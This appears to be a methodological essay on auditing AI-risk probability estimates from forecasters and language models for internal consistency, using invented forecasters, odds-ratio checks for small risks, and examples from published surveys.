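Even the direction of the correction depends on *why* the answers disagree. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 2 models on pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The violations followed a pattern that psychologists know from people, as if something pulled every probability towards 50%. One model that produces this pattern assumes that a forecaster with an underlying probability $\theta$ states, on average,

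$$(1-2\delta)\,\theta+\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the strength of the pull. Someone with $\delta = 0.02$ states about 2% for events that she considers nearly impossible.

The negation check can't detect this pull, because the pull raises the smaller probability by exactly as much as it lowers the larger one, and the two still add up to 100%. Dividing a risk into causes does detect it. With four unlikely causes, the pull raises each cause's probability by about $\delta$ but raises the stated total by only about $\delta$, so the causes add up to about $3\delta$ more than the stated total.

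In the audit, the excess is 7 points, which would make $\delta$ about 2.3%. Removing the pull would lower the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to about 8%, whereas the trader's prices raised it to 12.4%. The pull can't be the whole explanation, because it would imply a slightly negative underlying probability of organizational failure. But the example shows that making estimates consistent does not necessarily correct them. The models that Zhu and Griffiths tested are also old, and larger models showed smaller violations, so an evaluator would have to measure the pull in the model being evaluated.

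The stated total and the four causes together contain at least seven percentage points of error, even if the direct answer of 10% is right. The forecaster's own answers support anything from 10% to 17%, so a user should not rely on the difference between 10% and 15%. The answers about advanced AI imply a total risk of 13.6%, and 13.5 points of that come from futures in which advanced AI exists, so the 15% risk estimate for those futures is the one that needs justifying.

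### A 1% forecaster and a 30% forecaster

Two more invented forecasters answer the same questions. The table shows their answers next to the reconciled ones.

| Question | Reconciled forecaster | Low forecaster | High forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12.4% | 1% | 30% |
| No catastrophe by 2100 | 87.6% | 99% | 70% |
| Advanced AI by 2100 | 89.9% | 90% | 90% |
| Catastrophe, if advanced AI exists | 13.7% | 1.1% | 33% |
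| Catastrophe, if it does not | 0.9% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Loss of control | 5.9% | 0.5% | 18% |
| Competition | 2.9% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Malicious use | 2.2% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Organizational failure | 1.4% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Treaty | 29.9% | 30% | 30% |
| Catastrophe, if governments adopt it | 9.2% | 0.3% | 16% |
| Catastrophe, if they do not | 13.8% | 1.3% | 36% |

The low and high forecasters both pass every check exactly and get a perfect score, although their estimates differ by a factor of 30. For example, the low forecaster's answers satisfy 90% × 1.1% + 10% × 0.1% = 1%, and the high forecaster's satisfy 90% × 33% + 10% × 3% = 30%. Asking more questions would not necessarily distinguish them.

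If the true risk were 10%, the original forecaster would be the most accurate of the three on the main question but the only one to fail the audit. An evaluator who ranked the forecasters by their audit results would discard the best estimate and keep two bad ones.

We can still learn where the low and high forecasters disagree. Both give advanced AI a 90% chance of arriving, so better evidence about when it will arrive would not bring them closer together. They disagree about what happens afterwards, at 1.1% against 33%. If one of them had given advanced AI a 3% chance of existing by 2100, they would have been disagreeing about whether the technology will be built rather than whether it can be controlled.

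People rarely publish enough answers to make this possible. Six Samotsvety forecasters estimated the chance of AI killing more than a million people in one year, and their answers ranged from 1% to 40%. One explained the estimate as a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, with a 70% risk if it comes and a 20% risk if it does not. These numbers imply exactly 40%, which is one of the six answers. Another said they wavered between 0.2% and 20%. The comments don't show whether the forecasters who answered 1% and 2% doubted that superintelligence would come or that it would be dangerous.

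*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides existential risk from AI into four component probabilities and reports no known expert estimates of them. An evaluator could get estimates from AI systems within an hour. Kauk's 3,330 queries cost about $35, so putting all twelve audit questions to 241 models, five times each, would cost about $150 at the same average price. The results would show whether the models' 10% estimate comes with a set of premises or is only a number they repeat, but not how large the risk is.

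### Small risks slip through

The thresholds in the audit were lenient for a risk of 10%, and they are far more lenient for smaller ones. Suppose a forecaster states a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but its other answers imply 1%. The log-market score is

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{0.001\times 0.01}+\sqrt{0.999\times 0.99}\right)\approx 0.005,$$

half the amount that counts as a failure. The forecaster passes even though one of its numbers is ten times the other.

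A simple approximation explains why. When both probabilities are small, the score is close to

$$V\approx\left(\sqrt{m}-\sqrt{h}\right)^2,$$

so the forecaster passes if the two square roots differ by less than 0.1. The square root of 1% is itself 0.1. If the other answers imply a risk even slightly below 1%, the forecaster can therefore state any smaller number, including zero, and pass.

| Risk implied by the other answers | Direct answers that pass |
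|---|---|
| 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 10% | 4.8% to 16.8% |
| 1% | 1 in 16 million to 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 0 to 1.7% |

The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38%. A forecaster whose other answers implied that figure could state any probability from zero to 2.6%, which is most of the way to the AI experts' 3%.

The frequentist measure is even looser, since a direct answer of zero passes against any implied risk up to about 1.7%. Its imaginary forecaster simulates the world only 400 times. An event with a probability of 0.1% has about a two-thirds chance of never happening in those simulations, so this forecaster could not tell a risk of 0.1% from no risk at all. Paleka and colleagues also added a constant to the formula because some AI forecasters give at most three decimal places for probabilities near 0% or 100%. These were sensible choices for questions about elections and interest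 rates. Lowering the threshold for every question would make forecasters fail over trivial differences, such as the one between 50% and 52%.

### Checking ratios and odds

For small risks, evaluators should compare the *odds* that two answers imply:

$$R=\frac{m/(1-m)}{h/(1-h)}$$

turning the fraction upside down if it is less than 1. Paleka and colleagues based their threshold on answers of 50% and 60% to a question and its negation. The second answer implies 40%, so the odds are 1 and 0.667, and $R$ is 1.5. Using 1.5 as the threshold for every question keeps their standard in the middle of the scale and makes it much stricter at the ends.

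| Check | Stated risk | Implied risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented forecaster, treaty | 10% | 10.8% | 1.09 |
| Invented forecaster, negation | 10% | 12% | 1.23 |
| Invented forecaster, advanced AI | 10% | 13.6% | 1.42 |
| Invented forecaster, four causes | 10% | 17% | 1.84 |
| Rare-event example | 0.1% | 1% | 10.1 |

The rare-event example now fails by a wide margin. For very small risks, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the probabilities, which is easier to explain to a policymaker.

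An answer of zero makes the ratio between two estimates infinite, and rounding to one decimal place can turn 0.14% and 0.16% into 0.1% and 0.2%. Evaluators should ask for small risks in the form "1 in N" as well as in percentages, and ask for a more precise answer when a model gives zero. They should also measure how much the log-odds of repeated answers vary. If a model's answer to one question ranges from 0.1% to 0.4% between runs, a ratio of 2 between its answers to two questions could come from that variation alone.

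Comparing events can show whether a model's small probability estimate is meaningful. Paleka and colleagues suggest asking which of two events is more likely and checking the answer against the two probabilities. For example, Samotsvety puts the chance that an asteroid kills more than a million people in a single year of the next ten at about 0.02%. If a model gives AI a 0.01% chance of doing so and an asteroid 0.02%, but answers in another session that AI is more likely to do so, its probabilities contradict its ranking. Repeating the comparison with more and less likely disasters would narrow down the model's estimate of the AI risk without asking it for a number.

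Evaluators can also divide a small risk into steps with moderate probabilities. A 1% risk might be the product of a 50% chance of superintelligence by some date, a 20% chance that its developers lose control of it, and a 10% chance that they never regain it. People and models have more practice with probabilities of this size. But the product still needs a ratio check, because if each of the three estimates is too high by a factor of 1.5, the product is too high by a factor of 3.4.

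### When an audit is useful

An audit can justify rejecting an estimate for a particular purpose. Suppose a regulator requires stricter safeguards if the risk exceeds 5%. The first invented forecaster contradicts itself, but all five of its implied estimates are above 5%, so the contradiction doesn't affect the decision. If the limit were 15%, the estimates would fall on both sides of it, and the regulator could not use them until someone had found out why they differed. Likewise, a company should not cite a 0.1% risk as proof that its system is safe if the same model's other answers imply 1%.

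An audit can also measure the noise in a model's estimates if the evaluator repeats the questions. This noise limits how precisely anyone should interpret the numbers. Given the noise I estimated from Kauk's survey, a change from 10% to 12% between two versions of a model could easily be chance if each number came from a single query. A developer should not cite such a change as evidence that the new version tends to give higher estimates of AI risk.

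The audit can also identify the premise that people should argue about. If an AI system's 10% estimate depends almost entirely on a 15% risk once advanced AI exists, a critic can ask for the reasons behind the 15% and test them, for example by checking how often current systems escape their developers' control. Such reasons can be tested before 2100, unlike the estimate itself.

A government cannot use an audit to decide whether to believe the 1% forecaster or the 30% one. It also cannot use an audit to turn a pair of conditional risks, such as the first forecaster's 8% with a treaty and 12% without it, into an estimate of the treaty's effect.
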